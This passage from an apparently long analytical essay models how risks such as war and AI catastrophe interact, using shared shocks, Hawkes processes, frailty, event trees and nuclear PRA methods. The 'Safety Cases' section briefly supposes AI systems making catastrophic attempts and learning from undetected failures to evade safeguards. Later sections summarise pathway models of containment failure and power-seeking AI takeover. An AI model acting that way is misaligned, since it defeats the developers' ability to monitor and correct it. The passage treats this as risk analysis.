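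Adding the joint catastrophes to a world that already faced the other risks would instead raise the combined hazard from 0.012 to 0.016 a year, and the 20-year risk from 21.3 to 27.4 percent. But ordinary estimates of each risk already include the joint catastrophes, so holding each separate risk fixed is the right comparison for anyone who combines those estimates.

Marshall and Olkin also let each shock destroy a component only with some probability, and they arrive at the same distribution. A shared shock that destroys only one component then looks the same as a shock that could never have reached the other. Failure times alone can therefore hide much of the exposure that two components share.

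The model can also describe gradual damage. In a version in *Simple repair policies and decompositions for semi-coherent systems with simultaneous failures* (2026), all the components share a common process of wear, and each fails when the wear passes that component's limit. A sudden jump in wear can pass several components' limits at once. This is close to Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis.

Kundu combines shared shocks with load sharing to analyse data on blindness in diabetic patients. Each patient had laser treatment in one eye and the traditional treatment in the other. A sizeable share of patients had the same recorded time of blindness in both eyes, which earlier load-sharing models ruled out. In Kundu's model, both eyes can fail at once, and when only one fails, the failure rate of the other changes. In a model of global risk, some wars could likewise end civilisation outright,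 while others only raise the AI hazard.

### Events that trigger more events

In a Hawkes process, which the statistician Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, every event adds to the rate of later events, and each addition fades with time. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications*, mention earthquakes and their aftershocks, retaliation between gangs and chain reactions in stock markets. With a base rate λ and past events at times T₁, T₂ and so on, the rate at time t is:

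λ + μ(t − T₁) + μ(t − T₂) + …

The function μ describes how the effect of one event fades. The most common choice is αe^(−βt), where each event raises the rate by α and the increase then decays at rate β. The area under this curve, α/β, is the *branching ratio*, the average number of events that one event directly triggers. If the ratio is 0.5, an event directly triggers 0.5 events on average, those trigger another 0.25, and so on, which adds up to one extra event. The long-run rate is the base rate divided by 1 minus the branching ratio, so in this example it is twice the base rate.

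With several types of event, modellers need a triggering number for each pair of types. *Cumulants of Hawkes point processes* (2014) puts these numbers in a matrix, where each entry is the average number of events of one type that a single event of another type directly causes. Take survivable wars as type 1 and serious but survivable AI incidents as type 2, each with a base rate of 0.05 a year. Each AI incident triggers 0.3 wars on average, and each war triggers 0.4 AI incidents. If m₁ and m₂ are the long-run rates, then:

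m₁ = 0.05 + 0.3m₂

m₂ = 0.05 + 0.4m₁

The solution is about 0.074 wars and 0.080 AI incidents a year. The total rises by just over half, from 0.10 to about 0.153 events a year. Most of the increase, 0.035 events a year, comes from direct triggering. The events these trigger in turn add 0.012, and longer chains add about 0.006.

More events mean more risk if any event can turn into a catastrophe. Suppose each war and each AI incident has a 2 percent chance of becoming terminal. Without triggering, each type brings a risk of about 2 percent over 20 years, and the sum is just under 4 percent. With triggering, the total is superadditive, at about 5.9 percent if the triggered events follow quickly. Clustering slightly reduces the increase, because two terminal events in one cluster count as only one catastrophe.

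Small changes in the triggering numbers matter more as the process approaches the point where it *explodes*, meaning that the expected rate keeps growing instead of settling at an average. If neither type triggers its own kind, this happens once the product of the two triggering numbers reaches 1. In the example the product is only 0.12. Laub and colleagues explain that, in general, the process is stable if and only if the spectral radius of the matrix is below 1. This is the factor by which each generation of triggered events eventually grows or shrinks, and here it is about 0.35. If each event also triggered 0.5 events of its own kind, the factor would be 0.85 and the total rate 0.65 a year. At 0.7 events of its own kind, the factor would pass 1 and the process would explode, although every number in the matrix would still be below 1.

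Yang (2023), in *Analysis of Contagion in China's Stock Market*, fitted a matrix of this kind to days on which the Shanghai index rose or fell unusually sharply. On average, a sharp fall triggered about 0.39 sharp rises and 0.34 further falls, while a sharp rise triggered 0.38 further rises and 0.22 falls. The matrix's spectral radius is about 0.65, so the process is stable. Yang used 2,084 trading days to estimate four triggering numbers and two base rates, and set the speed of decay separately. There is far less data on wars between great powers, but records of cyberattacks are long enough for similar fits.

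Exponential decay in the effect of a past event is convenient because the current event rate then contains everything a forecaster needs to know about the past, which restores the Markov property. Seismologists model aftershocks with a curve that has a much longer tail, because those of a large earthquake can continue for ten years or more. If damage to treaties and institutions fades in a similar way, a model with exponential decay will undercount the late consequences of a war.

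### Hazards that depend on the time since a shock

A *semi-Markov* model keeps the states but relaxes the Markov property. The hazard of catastrophe and the recovery rate can depend on how long the world has been in its current state.

For a world that never returns to calm, only one part of the earlier solution changes. Let b(v) be the hazard v years after the shock, and let G(v) be e to the power minus b added up over those v years. G(v) is then the chance of surviving that long after a shock. The chance of avoiding catastrophe for T years is:

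S(T) = e^(−(s+a)T) + ∫₀ᵀ s e^(−(s+a)u) G(T − u) du

With a constant hazard, G(T − u) is e^(−b(T−u)) and the formula is the same as before. Most other hazards require numerical integration.

The risk from AI can depend substantially on how the hazard changes with time since a war. In the 20-year example, where a war immediately quadruples the AI hazard from 0.01 to 0.04, the risk is 32.8 percent. If the hazard instead stays at 0.01 for five years after the war, while rival governments build up their AI programmes, and only then rises to 0.04, the risk falls to 27.5 percent. The delay removes more than a third of the risk that wars add.

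The 20-year risk also depends on how much the length of spells in the raised-hazard state varies, not just on the average. With an average of ten years, the risk is 27.7 percent if recovery has a constant rate and 29.9 percent if every spell lasts exactly ten years. The constant rate gives a lower risk because it produces many short spells and a few very long ones, and much of the danger in the long ones falls after the 20 years are over.

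None of these changes alters the sign of the effect as long as the hazard after a shock never falls below its calm level. A semi-Markov model can also represent a hazard that drops while governments are alarmed and rises later, as the alarm fades but the damage remains. The sign of the effect then depends on how long a period is studied.

### Hidden causes that imitate causation

Two kinds of disaster can cluster even if neither affects the other. Deep distrust between governments, for instance, could make both war and reckless AI development more likely. Statisticians call an unobserved shared risk like this *frailty*. In the models that *Shared Frailty Methods for Complex Survival Data* (2022) reviews, frailty accounts for all the dependence within a group, so the failure times are independent once the frailty and the observed characteristics are known.

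Suppose war and AI are two terminal routes, and a hidden condition makes the world either dangerous or safe, with equal odds. Each route has a hazard rate of 0.02 a year in a dangerous world and 0.002 in a safe one, so its expected rate is 0.011. An observer outside the world then sees one of the two catastrophes at the start. That catastrophe is ten times as likely in a dangerous world, so the odds of a dangerous world become ten to one. The expected rate of the other route rises from 0.011 to 0.018, just as it would if the first event had made the second more likely.

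The total risk, however, is lower than it would be if the routes were independent. Over 20 years, each route alone has an 18.4 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the average of 33.0 percent in a dangerous world and 3.9 percent in a safe one. If the routes were independent with these same individual probabilities, the chance that at least one would cause a catastrophe would be 33.5 percent. Instead, it is 31.4 percent, the average of 55.1 percent in a dangerous world and 7.7 percent in a safe one.

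The total is lower because the two risks are concentrated in the same worlds. The chance that both routes would have led to catastrophe is 10.9 percent in a dangerous world and about 0.15 percent in a safe one. This overlap averages 5.5 percent, compared with 3.4 percent if the risks were independent. The plain sum of 36.9 percent counts the overlap twice, so subtracting a larger overlap leaves a smaller total. The hidden cause changes how catastrophes are spread across possible worlds without adding any, whereas a war that raises the AI hazard leads to some AI catastrophes that would not otherwise have happened.

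The two explanations also have different policy consequences. In the 20-year model where war quadruples the AI hazard, preventing all wars lowers the risk from AI from 32.8 to 18.1 percent. With the hidden cause, preventing war leaves the risk from AI at 18.4 percent. Tackling the distrust itself would be more effective, since a world known to be safe has a total risk of only 7.7 percent from both routes.

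Company defaults may cluster because one company's failure damages others (contagion) or because a bad economy hurts them all, and these explanations can be hard to separate using default data. Mori (2026), in *Identifiability of Contagion Components amid Environmental Fluctuations in Aggregated Default Counts*, analysed yearly default counts from 1920 to 2023 for companies rated by Moody's. Mori first fitted each explanation separately, and a shared economic environment matched the counts best. Mori then allowed the environment to vary from year to year and tested whether adding contagion improved the fit further.

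The evidence for contagion depended on its form. In one version, each additional default makes further defaults more likely. Adding this effect clearly improved the fit for all companies together and for those with low credit ratings, even when Mori used a more flexible model of the environment. In the other version, one infectious default puts every vulnerable company at risk, and further defaults add nothing. The varying environment accounted for most of that effect. This is discouraging for the three-state model, which also assumes that a second shock adds nothing. This simplest form of causation may be the hardest to distinguish from a hidden cause, at least in yearly totals.

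Rare events make the problem worse. The evidence for contagion was weaker among companies with high credit ratings, which together averaged only about two defaults a year. Mori had 104 years of data with about 40 defaults a year, and still could not rule out every form of shared environment.

Exact dates help more than yearly totals in telling whether events trigger one another or reflect changes in background danger. *Modeling and estimation of multi-source clustering in crime and security data* (2013) examines, among other records, fatal attacks in Fallujah, Iraq. The attack rate should stay high for a while after each attack if attacks trigger one another, but it may drop again soon if only the background danger fluctuates. The analysis found that both contagion and correlated fluctuations contributed to the clustering.

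An incomplete record of AI incidents could also make linked events look unrelated. *A Review of Self-Exciting Spatio-Temporal Point Processes and Their Applications* (2017) describes the same problem in disease data, where a self-exciting model treats cases caused by unrecorded infections as spontaneous and underestimates how many infections each case triggers.

A single model can include both explanations. Biswas, Ganguly and Mitra (2025), in *A Doubly-Flexible Model Based on Generalized Gamma Frailty for Two-component Load-sharing Systems*, let the first failure change the survivor's failure rate, as Freund did, and multiply all the rates by a hidden factor, called the frailty, that both components share. The model has eight parameters, and fitting it requires many similar pairs of components. They point out that analysts cannot check how well a frailty model fits, because nobody observes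 the frailty. With only one world history as data, the results would depend mostly on the model's assumptions.

### Warning events that lower the hazard

A frightening event may lead governments and companies to take precautions. In the model, the hazard after a shock, *b*, is then lower than the calm hazard, *a*. The table shows the risk from AI over 20 years for different values of *b*. As before, the calm hazard is 0.01 a year, shocks arrive at a rate of 0.05 a year and their effects are permanent.

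| Effect of a shock on the AI hazard | Hazard after the shock | 20-year risk |
|---|---|---|
| Removes it | 0 | 11.6% |
| Halves it | 0.005 | 15.0% |
| None | 0.01 | 18.1% |
| Halves it or quadruples it, with equal odds | 0.005 or 0.04 | 23.9% |
| Quadruples it | 0.04 | 32.8% |

Even if every shock led people to remove the hazard completely, protective responses would lower the risk only to 11.6 percent, because the catastrophe may come before the first shock. Harmful effects have no comparable limit. In the mixed case, half the shocks lead to reforms that halve the hazard and half do damage that quadruples it. The risk is then well above the 18.1 percent that applies if shocks have no effect, because halving the hazard removes 0.005 a year while quadrupling it adds 0.03. With these figures, shocks increase the risk overall if more than about 18 percent of them are harmful.

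Replacing the two possible outcomes with their average hazard, 0.0225, gives 25.0 percent instead of 23.9 percent. As in the earlier example, averaging the hazard first overstates the risk.

Caution may also fade. If people return to their old habits after ten years on average, shocks that halve the hazard lower the 20-year risk to 16.2 percent, compared with 15.0 percent if the caution lasts. Lasting reforms, such as permanent inspections, therefore reduce the risk more than a brief period of care.

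If every shock is protective, more frequent shocks lower the modeled risk of existential catastrophe, from 15.0 percent at 0.05 shocks a year to 11.7 percent at 0.2. These figures leave out the harm that the shocks themselves do. The result also assumes that people notice each event and respond correctly, which is much more plausible for a failure that investigators can trace to its cause than for a war.

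Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) made an early version of this argument for AI in *Safety Cases*. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a given setting. If *n* AI systems each have an independent probability *p* of causing a catastrophe, the obvious estimate of the total risk is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. They reject this formula partly because developers may notice and respond to a failed attempt. They call the planned response a *response policy*. In their simplest case, developers withdraw all their systems after detecting the first clear attempt and don't redeploy them until the safety case is approved again. A catastrophe then happens only if an attempt succeeds before developers detect one.

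Suppose that attempts are independent and that developers prevent any more once they catch one. Given enough attempts, the chance that one eventually succeeds is the probability that a single attempt succeeds divided by the probability that it either succeeds or is caught. If 1 percent of attempts succeed, developers catch 9 percent and the rest fail unnoticed, the risk levels off at about 10 percent. If developers did not respond, 100 attempts would carry a 63 percent risk of at least one success.

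Clymer and colleagues also explain why the attempts may not be independent. An AI system that fails without being noticed may learn about the safeguards and do better next time, so whether a survivable failure raises or lowers the hazard depends on whether it is detected. Simultaneous failures also weaken any response policy, because developers have no time to learn from one before the others occur. Shared shocks lower the total risk when the separate risks are held fixed, but they can also remove the protection that a warning would have provided.

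Ordinary Hawkes processes cannot represent protective responses because their events can only raise later rates. *Hyper Hawkes Processes* (Boyd, Warrington and colleagues, 2025) is among the papers that extend them so that events can also lower the rate, using a transformation that keeps the rate from becoming negative. Laub and colleagues note that events that suppress later ones tend to arrive at more regular intervals. But clustering does not rule out protective responses, since a hidden cause may produce clusters even while each event makes people more careful.

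A warning can also both reveal danger and lead people to reduce it. In the example with a hidden cause, one event raised the expected hazard of the other route from 0.011 to 0.018 without changing the actual hazard. If that event had been survivable and had led people to halve the hazard, the expected rate afterwards would be about 0.009. Someone comparing expert estimates from before and after the event would see a small fall, and could miss both that the hazard had been higher than estimated and that the response had halved it.

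## How these models differ from event trees

Analysts usually estimate the probability of rare disasters with event trees, which show the possible sequences of events as branches. They give each branch a probability and multiply along each path. Nuclear engineers have done this since the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, and several models of AI risk have the same form. A tree can give the same total probability as a multi-state model, but only if the analyst has already averaged over the dates on which a shock might come.

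### How an event tree works

An event tree starts from an *initiating event* that disturbs normal operation, such as a power cut at a nuclear plant. In the definition on the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Event tree* page, the tree then branches on whether each system that could respond succeeds or fails. Every path ends in either safe recovery or damage to the reactor core.

In an invented example, thieves steal a dangerous AI system once every ten years on average, a rate of 0.1 a year. The developer notices too late in 20 percent of cases, and emergency measures then fail to prevent a serious attack in 10 percent of those. The rate of serious attacks is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.002 a year, or one every 500 years.

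The 10 percent is the conditional probability that emergency measures fail, given that the developer noticed too late. Event trees therefore do not assume independence. With the right conditional probabilities, a tree can represent any dependence between its events.

The 20 percent might come from a *fault tree*, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. The NRC's *Top event* page explains that the systems listed across the top of an event tree are the starting points for fault trees. An OR gate connects causes when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate connects them when all must occur. If the developer notices too late only when automatic monitoring and human reviewers both miss the theft, an AND gate connects the two misses. If monitoring misses 40 percent of thefts and reviewers miss 50 percent, the probability that both miss is 0.4 × 0.5, or 20 percent, assuming the misses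 are independent. But if the reviewers look only at what the monitoring flags, they miss every theft that it misses, and the true figure is 40 percent.

### The war example as a tree

In the 20-year example, the AI hazard is 0.01 a year before a war and 0.04 a year after one. Wars arrive at a rate of 0.05 a year, and after a war the hazard never falls back to 0.01. The obvious event tree branches first on whether a war comes within 20 years, then on whether people lose control of AI in the same 20 years.

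For the first branch, imagine a clock that runs out on the date when the war is due, even if an AI catastrophe has come first. The chance that it runs out within 20 years is 1 − e^(−1), or 63.2 percent. If it does not, the AI hazard stays at 0.01 throughout and the risk is 18.1 percent. If it does, an analyst might apply the raised hazard for the full 20 years, which gives a risk of 55.1 percent. The total would then be:

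0.632 × 0.551 + 0.368 × 0.181 = 0.415

The correct total is 32.8 percent, not 41.5. The higher figure is wrong because it uses 55.1 percent, which is the risk if the hazard is raised from the first day. A war due within the 20 years comes 8.4 years in on average, which leaves only 11.6 years of raised hazard.

To get the conditional probability right, take a war in year u. The cumulative AI hazard over the whole period is 0.01u + 0.04(20 − u). Convert this to a probability for every possible u, then average the results, weighting each date by how likely the war is to come then. The answer is 41.4 percent, and the tree now gives the correct total:

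0.632 × 0.414 + 0.368 × 0.181 = 0.328

The 41.4 and 41.5 percent figures are close only by coincidence. The first is the correct chance of catastrophe in histories where the war's clock runs out in time, and the second is a wrong answer for the chance of catastrophe across all histories.

A simple fix is to assume the war happens on its average date, which gives a total of 33.4 percent. This is still slightly too high, for the same reason that averaging the hazard overstated the risk earlier.

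Questions put to experts can cause the same problem. In this example, the question "How likely is loss of control of AI by year 20 if there is a war?" has at least three correct answers. The answer is 55.1 percent if the war starts today, 41.4 percent if the war's clock runs out at some point in the period, and 36.4 percent if the expert considers only wars that actually happen, leaving out histories in which an AI catastrophe came first. The last figure belongs in a tree with a 58.2 percent chance of war and a separate branch for the 11.6 percent chance of a catastrophe directly from calm, which again gives a total of 32.8 percent. An expert's answer is of little use in the tree unless the analyst knows which question the expert had in mind.

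The analyst can also give the war a separate branch for each period in which it might start. The next table shows the results if the raised hazard applies from the beginning of the period in which the war starts.

| Length of each period | Chance of catastrophe if the war's clock runs out | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20 years | 55.1% | 41.5% |
| 10 years | 49.1% | 37.7% |
| 5 years | 45.5% | 35.4% |
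| 1 year | 42.3% | 33.4% |
| Exact dates | 41.4% | 32.8% |

A year-by-year tree is nearly a multi-state model, but it can become enormous. If the world can recover, each of the 20 years may be either calm or raised-hazard, which gives 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible histories. A multi-state model merges all branches in the same state on the same date, so at each date it tracks only the probabilities of those two states and the probability that the catastrophe has already happened. The Markov property justifies this merging.

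### What a tree leaves implicit

A tree's probabilities apply to one period. To extend the example from 20 to 40 years, the analyst has to replace all three probabilities. The chance that the war's clock runs out rises from 63.2 to 86.5 percent, the risk with a war from 41.4 to 67.9 percent, and the risk without one from 18.1 to 33.0 percent. The three rates in the multi-state model stay the same.

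A more important difference is how the branches end. In a reactor event tree, a path on which the safety systems work ends in safe recovery, and the analysis stops there. This is reasonable because engineers can inspect and repair the plant before restarting it. But a world that has survived a war may still be in the raised-hazard state. If an analyst records that outcome as "no catastrophe" and stops, the tree omits the raised hazard that makes the total risk exceed the sum of the separate risks.

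An event tree can include recovery. If the raised-hazard state would last two years on average (a recovery rate of 0.5 a year), the chance that a catastrophe comes before recovery is 0.04/(0.04 + 0.5), or 7.4 percent, provided there is enough time left for one or the other. But recovery returns the world to calm, where another war can start. Over 20 years, a tree that allows only one war gives a risk of 20.9 percent, even with exact dates, compared with the 21.9 percent found earlier when wars can repeat. It therefore leaves out more than a quarter of the risk that wars add.

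When wars and AI incidents make each other more likely, it is not obvious which to put first in an event tree. Either order can give the right total. However, the probability of a war given an AI incident then mixes wars that the incident helped to cause with wars that came before it. An analyst can avoid this by drawing a separate path for each order, but five events can happen in 120 orders. Feedback adds more paths because a tree cannot loop back to an earlier point. If a war leads to an AI incident and the incident leads to another war, each round needs its own branches, and the analyst has to decide where to stop.

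### The debate in nuclear safety

Nuclear engineers have argued about these limits since at least the 1980s. They call the whole method probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), and they call versions that follow a system through time *dynamic* PRA. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government research centre, lists two weaknesses of traditional PRA: the analyst fixes the order of events in advance, and the method does not represent the effects of timing explicitly. The second also makes it hard to model systems that move back and forth between states.

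Sandia's remedy is the *dynamic event tree*, which branches when a computer simulation of the plant's physics reaches a condition with more than one possible outcome. Wiltbank and Palmer explain in *Dynamic PRA Prospects for the Nuclear Industry* that new branches can therefore appear during the run, and that the same event can occur more than once.

One of their examples is a simulated reactor that has lost all power. A run ends in success if a diesel generator comes back in time and in failure if the metal casing around the fuel gets too hot. The researchers varied the generator's recovery time and the temperature at which the casing fails. Spacing the branching points evenly by probability produced 18 complete histories, and spacing them evenly by value produced 15, so a dynamic tree still depends on the analyst's choices. The software also drops any branch whose probability becomes negligible.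 An analyst of existential risk would have to set that limit with care, since the branches of interest may be among the least likely.

An error much like the one in the war example occurs in reactor studies. Wood, Prescott and colleagues (2017) point out in *Convolution Correction Factor Adjustments on Static PRA Models* that current models typically start an accident at "time zero" and count the running time of equipment from there. When several time-limited events interact, such as backup generators failing while engineers try to restore outside power, the result may be too high or too low. The error in the war example can also go in either direction. If a war halved the AI hazard instead of quadrupling it, applying the new hazard for the full 20 years would give a total of 12.7 percent instead of the correct 15.0 percent.

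In *Reassessing Nuclear Risk Assessment Using Marked Point Processes and Discrete-Event Simulation*, a conference paper from July 2026, Kee and Cheng object that classical PRA relies on long-run averages and treats initiating events as memoryless, meaning that the chance of one tomorrow does not depend on what has happened so far. They would instead simulate whole plant histories as sequences of dated and labelled events, including repairs and inspections, and measure the time until an accident. Part of this criticism also applies to the three-state model, in which wars arrive at a constant, memoryless rate.

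Kee and Cheng also think that static models overestimate the chance of backup systems failing together. Staff usually discover a fault during a test and remove its cause before an emergency, so a shared weakness is unlikely to last until the backups are needed. This is an example of a protective response that lowers the hazard after a warning. It depends on frequent testing, which is possible for pumps and to some extent for AI systems, but not for the world's response to a major war.

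Simulations need many runs to capture rare events, and they need data on repairs and dependencies that standard databases often lack. Their results are also harder to explain than a single accident frequency.

Criticism of static trees can go too far, however. In *Dynamic PRA for Nuclear Power Plants*, a paper for NRC staff, Siu expects dynamic methods to win acceptance eventually but insists that conventional trees do not ignore dynamics. Analysts already model how fires grow, how long operators have to act and when outside power is likely to return. They do much of this outside the tree and then enter the result on a branch.

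Siu gives the standard calculation for a recovery action. The action fails if the time required, T_R, is longer than the time available, T_A. If both are uncertain, the analyst averages over all combinations of the two to get the probability that T_R > T_A, and enters it in the tree. The 7.4 percent above is a probability of this kind, with the time until recovery as T_R and the time until catastrophe as T_A. The 41.4 percent comes from a similar average over the date of the war.

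Event trees work less well when several actions interact. Siu gives the example of a tree for a plant that loses outside power in bad weather. The tree has four time windows for restoring power, and which one applies depends on what the crew has done to keep the cooling system and batteries running. A simulation doesn't need these windows. It can start draining each battery only when its generator fails, let repairs proceed in parallel, and account for a shortage of staff. An engineer with little simulation experience built such a model fairly easily.

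Siu adds that a dynamic model and a conventional one should give comparable results if they share the same basic assumptions. The war example supports this, since the tree and the equations both give 32.8 percent once the dates are right. In practice, the two methods differ in which assumptions are easy to overlook.

Dynamic methods have most to offer in modelling human decisions. At Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, operators restricted or switched off a safety system. Siu argues that their training and the situation they faced, including the plant's changing behaviour, shaped these actions, so they were not random errors. Governments in a crisis are in a similar position. A fixed probability that a government responds badly does little to explain why a response that works in calm times might fail after a war.

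### When a tree is the better tool

More detail does not guarantee a better estimate. Siu warns that a model built from physical mechanisms will underestimate the risk if it omits an important one. At one plant, a worker trying to reach something stepped on a gas line and broke it, causing an explosion and a fire. Few modellers would think of including that. An estimate based on the overall record of failures covers such events even if nobody foresaw them.

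Event trees also suit problems with few steps and little time. The University of Idaho's *Event trees*, a textbook chapter, recommends them above all for accidents that several safeguards are meant to prevent. Misuse of an AI system fits this description because an attempt must get past the system's refusals, then the developer's monitoring, and then perhaps checks by a laboratory or bank. All this may happen within days, too quickly for background hazards to change much. A reader can also dispute each number in the tree separately.

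Timing errors are small over short periods. Over one year, the crude version of the war tree gives a risk of 1.14 percent and the exact model gives 1.07 percent, a difference of about 0.07 percentage points. Over 20 years, the difference is 8.6 points.

Even that may be smaller than the uncertainty in the inputs. Suppose experts put the chance of catastrophe given a war between 30 and 60 percent. The 20-year total then lies between 25.6 and 44.6 percent, a range of 19 percentage points. If the only evidence is their judgements about the 20 years as a whole, splitting these into rates of war, catastrophe and recovery adds assumptions but no information. The argument for splitting them anyway is that the timing error is systematic. It pushes the estimates of everyone who makes it in the same direction, so averaging more experts' estimates does not remove it.

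### Pathway models of AI risk

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a fault tree that is now mainly of historical interest. It predates large language models and deals with a "seed" AI that improves itself until it far exceeds human intelligence. An AND gate joins six conditions for catastrophe:

- Self-improvement can in fact produce superintelligence.
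- Someone builds a seed AI.
- Containment fails.
- Attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on them.

The model has no probabilities. At two points, Barrett and Baum labelled the gates "AND/OR?" because they were unsure whether one working safety measure would be enough or whether every measure had to work. The choice of gate can matter more than the exact inputs. If two measures each fail 30 percent of the time, independently, the chance of an unsafe outcome is 9 percent when both must fail and 51 percent when one failure is enough.

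Interactions could enter this model in at least two places. One is the date when someone builds the seed AI. Barrett and Baum note that an earlier date may make self-improvement slower and easier to contain but leaves less time to work out how to make the AI's goals safe. An earlier date could therefore make one of the six conditions less likely and another more likely. Barrett and Baum discuss this in the text, but the arrows in their diagrams show only the effects of interventions such as research review boards. The other place is a branch for "adversary failure", in which a rival team or a misguided government interferes with the safety work. A war could plausibly make that more likely, but the model doesn't include war or link to the fault tree of accidental nuclear war that Barrett and Baum had earlier helped to build. If containment works, the tree records no catastrophe and includes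 no later effects of the near miss.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* presents an interactive version, built with the modelling software Analytica, of a 2022 report by Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power. It multiplies six probabilities, each conditional on the steps before it. The first is the probability that people can build AI that plans and understands its strategic position, and the last is that a takeover by such AI would destroy humanity's potential. Carlsmith's estimates give a 5 percent risk. Users choose a period, but the calculation does not use its length, so anyone who changes the end date from 2070 to 2100 has to revise the estimates by hand.

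A survivable shock fits into this chain at the step where misaligned AI has caused a large disaster and people try to stop it. If they succeed, the path ends, so the chain doesn't include a second attempt in a world that the first one has made more careful or more fragile.

According to notes from a workshop on the model, participants estimating the chance of a large disaster had to consider worlds where safe AI already guards against unsafe AI, worlds where earlier failures had led to strong countermeasures, and worlds where the danger came without warning. Interactions therefore affect the result, but the model combines them into a single number. Two users who both enter 40 percent may disagree completely about what effect a warning would have.

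The model also allows each of the six probabilities to be uncertain, but it treats these uncertainties as independent, which the paper concedes is probably wrong. This assumption can greatly lower the estimated risk. Suppose each probability is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent. If the six vary independently, the average risk is 0.5⁶, or 1.6 percent. If they are always all high or all low, for instance because they all depend on how hard alignment is, the average is 26.6 percent. A shared cause raises the risk here because all six steps must happen, whereas the hidden cause in the earlier example of war and AI lowered the total because either catastrophe was enough by itself.

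An analyst can also sort catastrophes from artificial general intelligence (AGI) into those caused by loss of control and all others, and then split each group into recoverable and unrecoverable. This shows how much of the danger a narrow focus on loss of control would miss. For the percentages to add up, every catastrophe has to go into exactly one group, even a nuclear war that broke out partly because misaligned AI had misled a government. The analyst can include a shared cause by making both groups more likely when competition between developers is intense. To show one catastrophe affecting another, however, the tree would have to continue beyond "recoverable", where such trees normally stop. If recoverable catastrophes have a 15 percent chance of happening, and the damage from one in ten leads to an existential catastrophe later, a tree that stops there leaves out 1.5 percentage points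 of existential risk.

The October 2026 analysis by Sienicki and Sienicki addresses interaction most directly, but it doesn't estimate any probabilities. Under *compound failure*, they distinguish services that fail together because of a shared weakness, such as reliance on the same AI model, from services that cause one another to fail. This is the earlier distinction between a hidden cause and contagion.

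Expected losses can be added even when failures are linked, contrary to a common belief, as long as each loss is counted once. Suppose a power failure causes an average loss of 10 units and a communications failure an average loss of 5. The expected total is 15, whether or not the two tend to coincide. But if power cuts make communications failures longer, the average communications loss in the linked system may be 8, and the total is 18. Using the 5 from a study of communications alone would understate the total. The rule does not apply to existential risk, which is a probability and not an expected loss.

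Interaction could enter their framework through a formula that scores each route. The formula adds up factors such as capability and weak safeguards, includes a term for each pair of factors, and uses an S-shaped curve to convert the total to a score between 0 and 1. Sienicki and Sienicki give the pair terms no values, and they warn that a positive pair term does not guarantee a positive interaction in the final score. The curve can also create or hide interaction. Without a pair term, two factors might each raise a score from 0.02 to 0.12 alone but raise it to 0.50 together, which is more than their separate effects combined. If the score starts at 0.50, the same factors each raise it to 0.88 alone but only to 0.98 together.

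Their account of cascades includes feedback, which an event tree can show only by repeating its branches. For example, a communications failure hampers the emergency response, which delays repairs and makes the failure worse. They point out that such loops can also die out, and that finding out which happens requires evidence from the particular system.

Sienicki and Sienicki give an exact formula for a simple event tree. The existential risk is the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe times the chance that it proves permanent, plus the chance of a permanent loss without any such catastrophe, for example through a gradual loss of human control. They warn against judging a policy only by the chance that a catastrophe proves permanent. If the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent and one in five would be permanent, the existential risk from catastrophes is 2 percent. A policy that mostly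 prevents the milder catastrophes might cut the chance of a catastrophe to 4 percent and the existential risk to 1.6 percent. The world would be safer, but it would look less resilient because two in five of the remaining catastrophes would be permanent.

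## The parameters required and what experts have estimated

The three-state model of war and AI needs four rates and a period of years. Every value so far has been illustrative, and applying the model to the real world requires estimates instead. Forecasters have published many estimates of how often wars and other shocks may occur, but far fewer of how much a shock raises other hazards and how long the rise lasts. The size of any excess over the plain sum depends on both.

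### The inputs and their units

The table lists the inputs, with values from the 20-year example and an average recovery time of ten years.

| Input | Unit | War example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of each state, with a threshold | a rule | a war that humanity survives |
| Calm hazard of each route | per year | 0.01 for AI |
| Rate of each kind of shock | per year | 0.05 |
| Hazard multiplier for each shock and route | none (a ratio) | 4 |
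| Recovery rate after each kind of shock | per year | 0.1 |
| Trend in each rate | percent a year | none |
| Horizon | years | 20 |

The definitions need the most care because the other inputs depend on them. A lower threshold for what counts as a war makes wars more frequent but reduces the average war's effect on AI safety. An analyst who takes the shock rate from a list of all wars between great powers, and the multiplier from experts who were picturing a world war, will overstate the danger. If only one in five of the wars in the example quadrupled the AI hazard and the rest had no effect, the 20-year risk would be 20.4 percent instead of 27.7 percent.

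A steady rise in the hazard can matter as much as a shock. If the calm hazard of 0.01 grows by 5 percent a year, it reaches 0.027 after 20 years, and the 20-year risk without any wars is 29.1 percent, compared with 18.1 percent if the hazard stays constant.

### How many numbers interacting routes need

If n events can each happen only once and cannot be undone, the world has 2ⁿ possible states. Each event can still happen in half of those states, so a full model needs n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ transition intensities, which is 12 for three events and 80 for five.

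Cancer researchers face the same growth in the number of parameters when they model how tumours accumulate mutations. Their solution, the Mutual Hazard Network, gives each event a base rate, which every earlier event multiplies by a fixed factor. With one base rate per event and one multiplier for each ordered pair of different events, the model needs n² parameters, or 9 for three routes and 25 for five. Rupp, Lösch and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling metastatic progression from cross-sectional cancer genomics data*, extended the method to cancers that spread. Vocht, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *mhn*, fitted a Mutual Hazard Network to 12 mutations in 3,662 lung tumours. It has 144 base rates and multipliers, plus 12 parameters for how each mutation affects detection, while a full model of the mutations alone would need 24,576. Some of the multipliers were below 1, so the method can also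 represent events that make others less likely.

The simpler form assumes that the effects of events multiply, with no additional effect from any combination of them. If a war quadruples the AI hazard and a large cyberattack doubles it, then under this assumption the hazard after both is eight times what it would be with neither. The true figure could be close to four if both events raise the hazard by destroying trust between governments. It could also be 20 if some safeguards would survive either event alone but none would survive both.

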